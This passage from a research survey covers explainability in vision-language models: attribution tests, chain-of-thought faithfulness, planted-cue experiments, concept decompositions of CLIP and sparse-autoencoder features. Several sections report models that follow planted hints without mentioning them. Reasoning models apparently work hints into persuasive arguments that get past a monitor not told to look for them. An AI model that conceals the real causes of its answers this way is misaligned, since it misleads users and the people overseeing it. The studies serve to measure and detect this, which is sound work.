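Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems, using Qwen3-VL-8B. They kept each response fixed, removed or restored image patches in the order each method ranked them, and measured the probability the model still assigned to the whole response. VTRACE averaged 0.636 for insertion and 0.338 for deletion, about 7% and 9% better than the average of the best rival scores. In a separate test of its components, leaving out the indirect routes worsened both scores, lowering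 insertion from 0.631 to 0.578 and raising deletion from 0.327 to 0.362. These losses are about as large as VTRACE's lead over its rivals, so most of that lead came from the indirect routes. The deletion score was worse for wrong answers (0.398) than for correct ones (0.333). The best rival showed a similar gap, which suggests that wrong answers depend less on any small set of patches.

This test cannot confirm the route that VTRACE draws, because the response stays fixed. When the cap is removed from the image, "cap" and "badge" remain in the text that the model uses to predict "officer". The likelihood of the whole response may fall just because "badge" has become less likely. To find out whether the answer depended on the cap through those words, researchers would have to remove the cap and have the model generate its reasoning again.

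## Written explanations and whether they state the real reasons for an answer

Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation can name the object that affected the answer and describe how. But the explanation can be just as fluent when it gives the wrong cause.

### Reasons written after the answer and before it

Researchers call a justification post hoc if the model writes it after the answer. Such a justification can still be accurate, because while writing it the model has access to the internal vectors it computed when it chose the answer, and these may hold some information about the actual cause. But the model may not use them. It can instead give a good reason for the answer that anyone could work out from the photograph without knowing anything about the model.

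A chain of thought could reveal more, because the model conditions its answer on the chain. If the model can solve a multi-step problem only by writing out the steps, the text records part of the computation. But *Journey Before Destination* points out that a model can reach its answer directly from its internal features, through spurious correlations or language priors, regardless of what the chain contains.

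In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reasoning chain matters by cutting it short. They had 18 models reason about illustrated problems in maths, physics and general science, kept only the first few steps and asked for an answer at that point. On maths problems, models trained to reason at length got steadily more answers right as more of the chain was kept, while models trained only to follow instructions hardly improved. Many models favoured their final answer before the first step or soon after it, and the rest of the chain mostly reinforced that choice, whether it was right or wrong. Much of such a chain may therefore be a post hoc justification, even though it appears before the answer.

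In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down increases with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Süss (2026), in *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models*, asked seven models to judge how a sentence relates to a picture, and tested their explanations by removing objects from the pictures. The explanations were usually faithful, and those written after the answer were more faithful than those written before it.

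### Learning to explain by imitating people

Early systems learned to explain from human examples. In 2018 Dong Huk Park and colleagues published VQA-X, a collection of questions about photographs with answers and short reasons that people had written for them. A model trained on such data receives the image *I*, the question *Q* and the answer *a*, and learns to predict the human explanation *e* word by word. Training minimises

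$$L=-\sum_t \log p\,(e_t\mid I,Q,a,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})$$

NLX-GPT, the 2022 model that writes its answer and explanation as one sentence, was trained in much the same way, except that it also had to predict the answer.

The training formula ignores how the model reached its answer. Suppose one model recognises a mallard by its bill and another by the buoy beside it. Both answer "a duck", and both are trained on the same human explanation, which mentions the bill. Training rewards them equally for reproducing that explanation, although it is true only of the first. The usual scores also ignored how the model reached its answer, since they counted how many words and phrases a generated explanation shared with a human one.

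*Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025) shows the limits of such automatic scores and proposes human ratings instead. Raters can catch explanations that are well worded but wrong, though their ratings can't measure faithfulness either. Kayser also trained models on explanations taken from radiologists' reports. With larger models and chain-of-thought prompting, diagnoses became more accurate as well, which suggests that writing imitated reasons before the diagnosis can help a model. This doesn't show that a given explanation states what decided the diagnosis.

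Newer models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which they try many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their written reasoning can also fail to reflect the real reasons for their answers. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examined models whose chains of thought include both visual information and text. The visual information was often inaccurate even when the answer was right. Corrupting it left the answers almost unchanged, whereas altering the text changed them considerably. The paper attributes this to the reward, which encouraged models to include visual information but did not depend on whether it was correct.

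### Testing explanations with planted cues

Researchers can test whether an explanation states the real reason for an answer by creating a case where they know the reason. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a different option but has no bearing on which option is correct. If the model switches to that option, the cue caused the change, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test on text-only models in 2023.

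For the mallard, the cue could be the sentence "I think it's a goose". If the model now answers "A goose" and gives the bird's long neck as its reason, the explanation has left out the one thing that is known to have changed the answer. The rate of mention counts only the switched answers:

$$\text{mention rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose explanation gives the cue as a reason}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

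The count must exclude explanations for answers that didn't switch, because a cue that had no effect on an answer doesn't belong in its explanation.

A switch can also happen by chance, since most models pick their words partly at random. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question with the cue and ten without it. If a model chooses option B once in ten tries without the cue and five times with it, the cue accounts for at least four of those five choices.

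### Cues in the text and cues in the image

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this test to vision-language models, placing cues in images as well as in text. Their main experiment used 100 questions from the CV-Bench collection. In each question, coloured boxes mark two objects in a photograph, such as a pillow and a desk, and the model must choose which is closer to the camera. Each text cue had a rough counterpart in the image.

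| Cue in the text | Counterpart in the image |
|---|---|
| A hint such as "According to me, the answer is (B)" | A hint printed on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

These questions came in pairs that differed only in whether the cue pointed to the right answer or the wrong one. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the model was right only when the cue helped, and *b* the number in which it was right only when the cue misled. With *N* pairs, the gap in accuracy and the statistic for testing whether it could be chance are

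$$\text{gap}=\frac{a-b}{N},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

If *a* is 20 and *b* is 5 among 100 pairs, the gap is 15 percentage points and the statistic is 9, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Balasubramanian and colleagues examined explanations only for cues that passed this threshold.

GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then classified each chain of thought by whether it gave the cue as a reason, mentioned the cue but dismissed it, or left it out. Only those that gave the cue as a reason counted as faithful.

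The study covered twelve models. Six were ordinary instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and InternVL families. The study classified LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1 as having learned to reason from worked examples. QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Some mentions may be missing because OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's chain of thought, and Gemini's had to be obtained with a prompt.

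On CV-Bench, the eight models that had not been trained to reason with reinforcement learning almost never gave a cue as a reason for their answer, however strongly it affected them. The other four gave cues as reasons much more often and were also less affected by them. But they mentioned text cues more often than image cues, and hints more often than subtle markings. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. They were more likely to mention a cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. Showing the models 25 solved examples in which the cue always gave the answer away did not make them mention it more.

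Balasubramanian and colleagues also looked at spurious correlations that the models had learned in training. They had no pairs for this test, because it is hard to reverse the correlation in a real photograph without changing anything else, so they compared accuracy on two separate sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the cue is the habitat in the background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the cue is gender, since most of the blond people in the collection are women.

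How often models gave a cue as a reason depended on the cue as well as on the model. On Waterbirds, they cited the habitat in 41% to 94% of cases. That range includes the ordinary instruction-following models, which almost never mentioned cues on CV-Bench. On CelebA, eleven of the twelve models never gave gender as a reason for the hair colour, and QVQ did so in 1% of cases, although many chains mentioned the person's gender.

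Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. For example, water is a sensible clue that a bird is a water bird, but the thickness of a drawn box is not a sensible clue to distance. Training on human explanations would produce this pattern, because people write down reasons that other people accept. The researchers did not test this idea, and they acknowledge that they have no theory of why models mention some cues but not others.

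The comparison with CelebA is also weak because, without pairs, no one can tell which individual answers depended on the cue. The gap in accuracy was 7 to 64 percentage points on Waterbirds but never more than 10 on CelebA, where one model did slightly better on the photographs that went against the correlation. Gender may not have affected most of the answers about hair, and if it didn't, the explanations that left it out were accurate in doing so.

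### Traces that argue for one answer and give another

In some of the unfaithful chains, the reasoning led to the correct answer, but the model then abruptly gave the biased one without rationalising it. Balasubramanian and colleagues call chains with this kind of reversal inconsistent. In one, the model described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then answered that the refrigerator was closer. In another example, the model gave reasons why the desk could not be closer than the pillow, then chose the desk and cited the hint as the reason. That chain is inconsistent but still faithful, because it states the cause of the reversal.

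Inconsistent chains were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. In the models without reinforcement learning, most inconsistent chains did not mention the cue. An unexplained reversal could therefore warn a reader that something outside the stated reasoning decided the answer, even if the reader cannot tell what it was. This warning is less likely with image cues, which produced fewer inconsistencies than text cues and which models were also less likely to mention. Nobody has yet shown that the warning works outside such experiments.

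### Newer models

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues come closest to a replication on newer reasoning models. They compared Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, with the older, instruction-following Qwen2.5-VL. The maths problems appeared entirely inside the image, so the only misleading text was the planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. Another model, the monitor, read each chain of thought. In one task, the monitor was told that there might have been a hint and had to judge whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it was told nothing about hints and had to judge whether the model had relied mainly on the image or on text.

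As in the earlier study, the reasoning models mentioned the hint more often, and a monitor that was looking for hints could often detect its influence. A monitor that didn't know to look for hints, as a reader in practice wouldn't, did worse on the reasoning models than on the older ones. The reasoning models worked the hint into long, coherent arguments that read like careful study of the diagram, while the older models' short chains of thought often contradicted the image in ways the monitor could notice.

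Moving most of the hints from the text into the image changed neither their effect nor how easily the monitor detected it. This suggests that the earlier difference between text and image cues was partly a difference between cues that state an answer and cues, such as a thicker box, that only favour one.

A model can mention cues more often in its explanations without becoming better at resisting them. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a shape among several polygons and marked the image to endorse a wrong option. On 50 scenes that the model had solved without cues, it chose the endorsed option 44 times, and 40 of those explanations mentioned no cue. When the text also endorsed the same wrong option, the model chose it 49 times, but only 6 explanations mentioned no cue.

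The explanations had not become much more complete either. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the text cue, 3 only the marks in the image, 5 both and 6 neither. Asking the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced unacknowledged errors from 6 to 0 on 40 scenes, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer on 39 of those scenes, as before.

The three other open models in the study, including Qwen3.5-9B, varied, as did the commercial models. On one set of visual questions, a small GPT-6 model followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On the polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned them every time. These runs were small and used different procedures, so they are weak evidence of which company's models are more faithful. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also caution that their results may not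 apply to models that reason at length.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that planted-cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over millions of numbers, so a few sentences about it must leave things out. An explanation that omits a cue may still be right about everything it includes.

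They support this with experiments on small text-only models. By the planted-cue test, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if a model omits a cue only to be brief, it should mention the cue in some of its other attempts. So they drew many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the cue. With *n* switched answers, of which *c* came with a mention, that chance is

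$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When the cue was a professor's opinion, the figure for Gemma 3 came close to 0.9 with 16 explanations, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the cue was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares beside the right answers, generating more explanations made little difference. Brevity may therefore explain some omissions, but not why the models omitted the subtle cues, which resemble the ones that vision-language models leave out.

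The figure can also be high when a model rarely mentions the cue. If a model mentions it in only 13% of its explanations, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentions it is about 89% (1 − 0.87^16). A user normally reads only one explanation, which has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the chain of thought with three dots, and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the planted-cue test passed this one. But a chain can affect the answer without stating the real reason for it. Suppose the cue "I think it's a goose" leads the model to write that the bird has a long neck, and the long neck then leads it to answer "A goose". Deleting the chain may well change the answer, even though the chain doesn't mention the cue. They also report that hints can influence answers through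 chains that never mention the hints.

Sometimes a chain of thought affects a model's final answer because it contains an answer to copy, rather than because of its reasoning. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and supplied the beginning of its response. When that beginning was the model's own chain of thought from the misleading version, it got 3 right. With the chain it had written for the same question without the cues, it got 30 right. Supplying only the answer from that cue-free response produced 38 right answers, while supplying the chain with the answer edited out produced 1. The edited chains contained mostly generic statements about strategy, so this doesn't prove that good reasoning is useless, but it shows how easily researchers using such a test can mistake the effect of a copied answer for the effect of reasoning.

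Some omitted causes are minor. If a model was almost evenly split, a cue that moved the probability of an option from 0.49 to 0.51 could flip the answer, and a fair summary could leave it out. Counting flips does not distinguish this cue from one that moved the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, but repeated sampling of the kind that Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used does. Minor influence can't explain most of the omissions in the polygon experiment, where the marks alone led to the wrong answer in 44 of 50 scenes that the model could otherwise solve. When the text cue was also present, either cue might have been enough to produce the wrong answer, so omitting the marks from the explanation is easier to justify.

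A model may also be unable to report a cause. The thickness of a box could shift the answer even if the model does not represent thickness in a form it can put into words. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test whether their models could identify the marks, so they cannot tell whether the models failed to recognise the marks or recognised them but could not or did not report them. Asking the models directly which box is thicker would help distinguish these cases. The distinction makes no difference to someone deciding whether to accept the answer, because the cause is missing from the explanation either way.

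Being incomplete also does not excuse an explanation for giving false reasons. In one polygon scene, the model correctly reported that a shape was purple when it had no cues, but reported that the same shape was red when it had a misleading cue. Even a very short summary of its reasons would not need that false statement. Checking explanations against the image can expose some false statements, but not a reason that is true but irrelevant, such as the jetty behind the mallard.

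*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) tests the reasons given in an explanation. An automated procedure extracts the visual features the explanation cites, edits them in the image with a generative model, and asks the question again. If a model gives a duck's green head as the reason for its answer, changing the head's colour should affect the answer or at least the explanation. On 120 questions about everyday photographs, the procedure found substantial gaps in faithfulness in several models. An unchanged answer is not conclusive, though, because the model may still recognise the duck from its bill and feathers, even if the head had mattered too.

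## Explanations built from concepts inside the model

If a model labels a photograph "a husky" and the heatmap highlights the area around the dog, the model may have responded to snow, pine trees or a blurred background. A concept explanation would identify which, for example "snow", if researchers can find that concept in the network and show that it affected the answer.

Explanations in words are even more useful when two features occupy the same pixels. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on handwritten digits in which every five was red and every eight was green. A heatmap would highlight the strokes of the digit whether the classifier relied on their colour or their shape. Koller and colleagues transplanted parts of the classifier into CLIP, compared the images with captions about colour and captions about shape, and found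 that colour was the dominant concept.

Concept methods start from a model's internal vectors rather than asking the model to write down which concepts it used. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations by having four generative models justify their classifications with lists of visual features, if-then rules or formal logic. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required format became more formal.

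### Labelling attention heads with text

Each layer of CLIP's image encoder adds its result to a running total, so the final image vector is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to split the vector by attention head. With *c<sub>h</sub>* for the contribution of head *h* and *r* for everything else, the image vector *u* and its score against a text vector *v* are

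$$u=\sum_h c_h+r,\qquad s(I,T)=\frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\Big(\sum_h c_h\cdot v+r\cdot v\Big)$$

The same split works for the difference between two scores. For the mallard, the 0.02 gap between the scores for "a duck" and "a goose" might consist of 0.013 from a head that responds to locations, 0.004 from one that responds to animals and 0.003 from the rest.

To find out which parts of the model matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced contributions with their average over many images, which removes whatever is specific to one image. Doing this to every contribution that did not come from attention in a large version of CLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging the attention layers also made little difference, except in the last four, which left 64 heads to label.

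Every contribution lies in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so it can be compared with sentences. TextSpan, the labelling algorithm, starts from a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It runs many images through the model and looks for the description whose match with the head's output varies most from image to image. A description that matches every image equally well would say nothing about what the head distinguishes. If *c<sub>k</sub>* is the head's output for image *k* and *t* is the vector of a candidate description, each round does the following:

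$$t^*=\arg\max_t\ \operatorname{Var}_k\,(c_k\cdot t),\qquad c_k\leftarrow c_k-\frac{c_k\cdot t^*}{\lVert t^*\rVert^2}\,t^*$$

In the second step, the algorithm removes what the chosen description covers from both the output and the remaining candidates, so the next description chosen has to cover something new.

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled one head "shapes" because its top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads specialised in colours, textures, letters, counting or places. A head's output is also a sum over image patches, so researchers can draw a heatmap for a single description. In one photograph, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France".

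When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 descriptions, accuracy was still 72.77%. This is limited support for the labels, because each head in this model can vary its output in only 64 directions, so 60 directions of almost any kind will retain most of it. ChatGPT's descriptions also preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions did, at every number of descriptions from 10 to 60, which is better evidence. There is some causal evidence too, since removing the heads labelled with locations made CLIP rely less on the background when classifying birds.

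The decomposition counts only direct contributions. If an early layer detects the buoy and a late head passes the result on, the decomposition attributes the whole effect to the late head. Some heads had no recognisable role, perhaps because they work only in combination or because the pool lacked the right description. The researchers had extended the pool by hand after noticing certain patterns, for instance by asking ChatGPT for more colours, so their expectations partly determined which labels were available. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to several versions of CLIP and also automated the last step. People labelled five heads, and ChatGPT labelled the others from those examples. The roles of the heads were less entangled in the larger models.

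### An image as a short list of words

SpLiCE, the method in Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, ignores the parts of the network and describes only the finished image vector. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after some filtering. SpLiCE looks for a few entries whose text vectors add up to the image vector. With *z* for the image vector, *C* for the matrix of concept vectors and *w* for the weights, it solves

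$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_k w_k$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues forbid negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. A negative amount of "tiger", for example, has no clear meaning. They also have to subtract the average image vector from *z* and the average concept vector from the columns of *C*, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space.

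In a simplified case where the concept vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, each weight is the concept's match with the image minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.25 and invented matches for the mallard photograph, the result is:

| Concept | Match with the image | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| duck | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| swan | 0.20 | 0 |

The list "duck, water" is a good summary, since the vector rebuilt from it has a cosine of 0.94 with the original, but it omits "swan". If the swan component of the text vector is 0.1 larger for "a duck" than for "a goose", then swan contributes 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the difference between the scores, which is the entire difference. A short list of the most prominent concepts in an image vector can therefore omit the concept that determined which of two answers scored higher. Actual concept vectors also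 overlap, so the weight that "duck" and "mallard" could share may all go to one of them.

The lists for real photographs usually had between 5 and 20 concepts and described the images well. They included the words on a sign and, for a close-up, "macro shot", which suggests that CLIP's image vectors contain information about written text and camera distance as well as objects. Classification with the rebuilt vectors was nearly as accurate as with the originals. However, the rebuilt vectors did not point in quite the same direction as the originals, and the vocabulary was often no better than random vectors at reproducing that direction.

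Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly noise, but some of it was meaningful. ImageNet contains many species, such as the red-breasted merganser, whose names don't fit the vocabulary, and adding the class names to it improved accuracy considerably.

To test an intervention, they set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%, so the weights separate the two kinds of information fairly well. But the classifier used the rebuilt vectors, not CLIP's own, so the result is weak evidence of what CLIP relies on with its original vectors.

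### Learning the dictionary from the model

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) distinguishes SpLiCE, whose dictionary is fixed in advance, from methods that learn their dictionaries. A learned dictionary can include concepts that have no common name, but its entries come without labels.

The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the internal vectors of the model they want to explain. It turns each vector *h* into a much longer list of activations *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *h* from that list:

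$$f=\max\big(0,\ W(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

*W*, *b* and the directions *d<sub>j</sub>* are learned. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one concept. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations.

The main argument for this extra network is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored each unit in CLIP by how similar the images that activate it are. In 1,000 comparisons, people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of the features scored better than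 the neurons.

The advantage of features over neurons may be smaller in generative models. In *Line of Sight* (2025), expert raters found both highly interpretable in LLaVA-NeXT, and features only slightly more so. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that neurons in language models are more readable than most researchers thought. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

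CoX-LMM, which Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, learns a much smaller dictionary for a single word. To study "dog", it collects photographs for which the model wrote "dog" in its caption and takes the internal vector from which the model predicted that word. These vectors form the columns of a matrix *Z*, which the method splits into 20 concepts *U* and their activations *V*:

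$$\min_{U,V}\ \lVert Z-UV\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert V\rVert_1\qquad\text{with } V\ge 0,\ \lVert u_k\rVert\le 1$$

As in SpLiCE, a concept can be present or absent but never negative, though the concept vectors may contain negative numbers because the model's internal vectors do.

Each concept has two descriptions. One is the five photographs that activate it most. The other is the list of most probable words when the concept vector is fed to the model's output layer, much as the logit lens does for image positions. In a captioning model built from CLIP and a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the concepts for "dog" included black dogs, long hair, puppies, running and playing, dogs with cats, and hot dogs. On new photographs of dogs, the words for the most active concept scored 0.61 for matching the image, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for captions written by people. In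 the early layers, the words matched the photographs no better than random ones.

Parekh and colleagues set out to understand the model's internal vectors rather than explain its output, so they did not test whether "long hair" influenced the word "dog". Their method also uses only photographs whose human captions mention a dog, so if the model describes a dog that isn't there, the dictionary may have no concept for whatever caused the error.

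### How features get their names

A dictionary for a whole model can have more than 100,000 entries, too many for people to label. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained an autoencoder with 131,072 features on LLaVA-NeXT-8B and used a model nine times as large to name them. For each feature, the larger model was given the five images that activated the feature most, with everything but the active patches blacked out, and looked for what they had in common. A second model's approval of these names is a poor substitute for a human check. GPT-4o judged 89% of a sample of names consistent with the highlighted regions, but human experts judged only 75% consistent, and their ratings were much lower than GPT-4o's for colours and for parts of objects.

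Names based on top images also rest on correlation. If a feature responds to branches, and most photographs with branches also show a bird, the naming model may call the feature "bird". Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by using no photographs. They give the model a blank white image, add one feature to the image encoder's internal vectors at every position, and ask the model what it sees. For one feature in Gemma 3's encoder, the top images led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries.

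Ferrando and colleagues looked for this mistake among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. When the naming model was given whole photographs overlaid with heatmaps, it gave animal names to 125 features that the blank-image method had assigned to the background. When everything but the active patches was blacked out, this happened with only 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. These figures aren't error rates for all features, because the 300 were chosen for their disagreement and the blank-image names were treated as correct.

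Blank-image names were worse on average. To test a name, Ferrando and colleagues used an image generator to draw what the name described, then checked whether the feature responded more strongly to the drawings than to random photographs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, names from the blank image scored 0.68 for Gemma 3, and names from top images with heatmaps scored 0.79. Adding the feature while the model processed the feature's top images gave the best names, at 0.84. Larger language models also produced better blank-image names.

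Part of the difference may be real rather than a naming error. Top images show what activates a feature, while the blank image shows how the feature affects the model's output. For example, a feature that responds to white objects on water could make the model more likely to answer "swan". Someone explaining a wrong answer would need to know both what activates the feature and how it affects the output.

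Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, save themselves the naming by using features that already have labels. Researchers have trained autoencoders on the text processing of several language models and published a label for each feature. Kravets and colleagues train a new projector for a LLaVA-style model, with an added penalty that forces the visual tokens to be easy to rebuild from those text features:

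$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{text}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\big\rVert^2$$

Here *e<sup>l</sup>* stands for the visual tokens in layer *l*, and *M* is the set of layers to which the penalty applies. With the penalty, the labels of the most active features matched something in the image more than three times as often. However, the labels explain a newly trained model, so people cannot use the method to understand an existing model without changing that model.

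A map of where a concept is active can mislead people about where the object is, even if the concept is right. For features such as "cat", Kravets and colleagues checked whether the visual token that activated the feature most lay within the box around the object. It did in 93% of cases with the image encoder DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and in 20% with CLIP, although CLIP's figure was higher with larger language models. CLIP's training rewards a good summary of the whole image, so a patch of background can contain information about a cat elsewhere in the image.

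### Adding and removing features

A feature's name, if correct, tells us what the model detected, but not whether the answer depended on it. In the husky photograph, the feature "snow" would be active whether or not the snow affected the answer. Researchers test for this effect by changing the feature's activation, then running the rest of the model to see whether the answer changes.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* changed the activation of individual features in the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5. When the model was given a white image and asked for a short love poem, it wrote more about pencils as the activation of one feature rose. In a second test, the model described a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. As the "knife" feature was lowered, the model first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, but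 it still described the strawberries. The paper also strengthened 1,000 features one at a time and asked for a one-word description of the white image. The similarity between that word and the images that activate the feature rose from 0.21 to 0.26 on average. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.19 and correct pairs 0.28, so the effect was substantial but incomplete.

Zhang and colleagues had less success with features from inside the language model. They strengthened 100 features representing objects and asked the model what was in a white image, but the answer changed for only 11 of them. The features came from the 25th of 32 layers, where much of the answer may already be determined. They also note that such results depend heavily on the prompt. A feature that doesn't change the answer for a white image might still affect the answer for a real photograph.

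For a single answer, the more relevant question is what would have happened without a feature. Zhang and colleagues measured the model's preference *D* for "yes" over "no" and estimated the effect of setting feature *j* to zero at one token:

$$\Delta D_j\approx -f_j\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_j}$$

This method is quick because one backward pass covers all features, but it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. The researchers used it on a map of South America that did not show Bolivia, after the model had wrongly answered "yes" to a question about the country. The features that favoured "yes" were active on relevant parts of the map, but the word "Bolivia" in the question contributed most. The researchers guessed that the model was relying on prior knowledge of Bolivia and needed to give more weight to text in the image. They strengthened a feature for the word "Barcelona"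 on street signs, and the model no longer gave the wrong answer. Nobody would have predicted this from the feature's name. An intervention can thus confirm that a feature has an effect while casting doubt on its name.

Kravets and colleagues changed features only at the tokens that covered a particular object. In their example, "a running dog" became "a running cat" and the rest of the description stayed the same. Their method was 35% more successful at removing objects and 47% more successful at replacing them than the best method that worked on the image encoder alone.

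In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) tested whole sets of features in Qwen3-VL-8B, using puzzles with coloured shapes on a grid. Setting less than 0.5% of the features to zero changed 57% of the answers, so the model depended on them. Doubling the features typical of a task changed 11% of the answers in the test set but raised accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points. When Zhou combined these with features typical of reasoning in general and scaled both by 0.5, accuracy fell by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that the two sets interfere with each other. By Zhou's own formula, however, a factor of 0.5 halves the features instead of strengthening them, so accuracy may have fallen because the model lost useful information.

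Matthieu Cord's slides on later work with CoX-LMM, *Explainability framework for large multimodal models*, describe a way to change captions without choosing features by hand. The method compares a model's internal vectors before and after further training, averages the difference for each concept, and adds that average to the original model. Other recent methods use features mainly for control. *Dr. No* (2026) adjusts them so that a model declines questions that can't be answered from the image, and *NeuronEye* (2026) activates groups of question-relevant features in selected image patches.

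### Unstable dictionaries and lost information

Two autoencoders can learn different features from the same model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a text-only language model, varying only the random starting values, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. If one autoencoder learns a "swan" feature and another splits the same information between "white bird" and "long neck", the explanation of the same answer will depend on which autoencoder the researchers trained.

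Both lists might be accurate, just as two people can describe a scene in different words. An intervention on "swan" is also still valid evidence about that direction, whatever other dictionaries contain. But a concept's absence from one list is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because another training run might have found it. Researchers can train several autoencoders and rely on the features that recur. SpLiCE avoids this problem because its vocabulary is fixed, but it can't find concepts outside that vocabulary.

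Autoencoders also lose part of each vector, and they lose more when fewer features are active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the reconstruction captured 75% of the variation in CLIP's vectors with 50 active features per image, 67% with 20 and 31% with one. Stricter limits on the number of active features also made each feature more focused on a single concept, so explanations that are easier to read leave out more of what the vector contains.

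This loss can distort an intervention. If researchers change one feature and then give the model the rebuilt vector, the answer may change because of everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Zhou avoids this by keeping the original vector and changing only the part that belongs to the chosen feature:

$$h'=h+(g-1)\,f_j\,d_j$$

A factor *g* of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles it. Whatever the autoencoder missed stays in place.

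The part of the vector that the listed concepts don't capture has no name, and an answer may depend on it. Researchers can check this for any particular answer by giving the model the rebuilt vector without changing any features. If the answer changes from "a duck" to "a goose", the original answer depended on something outside the list of concepts.

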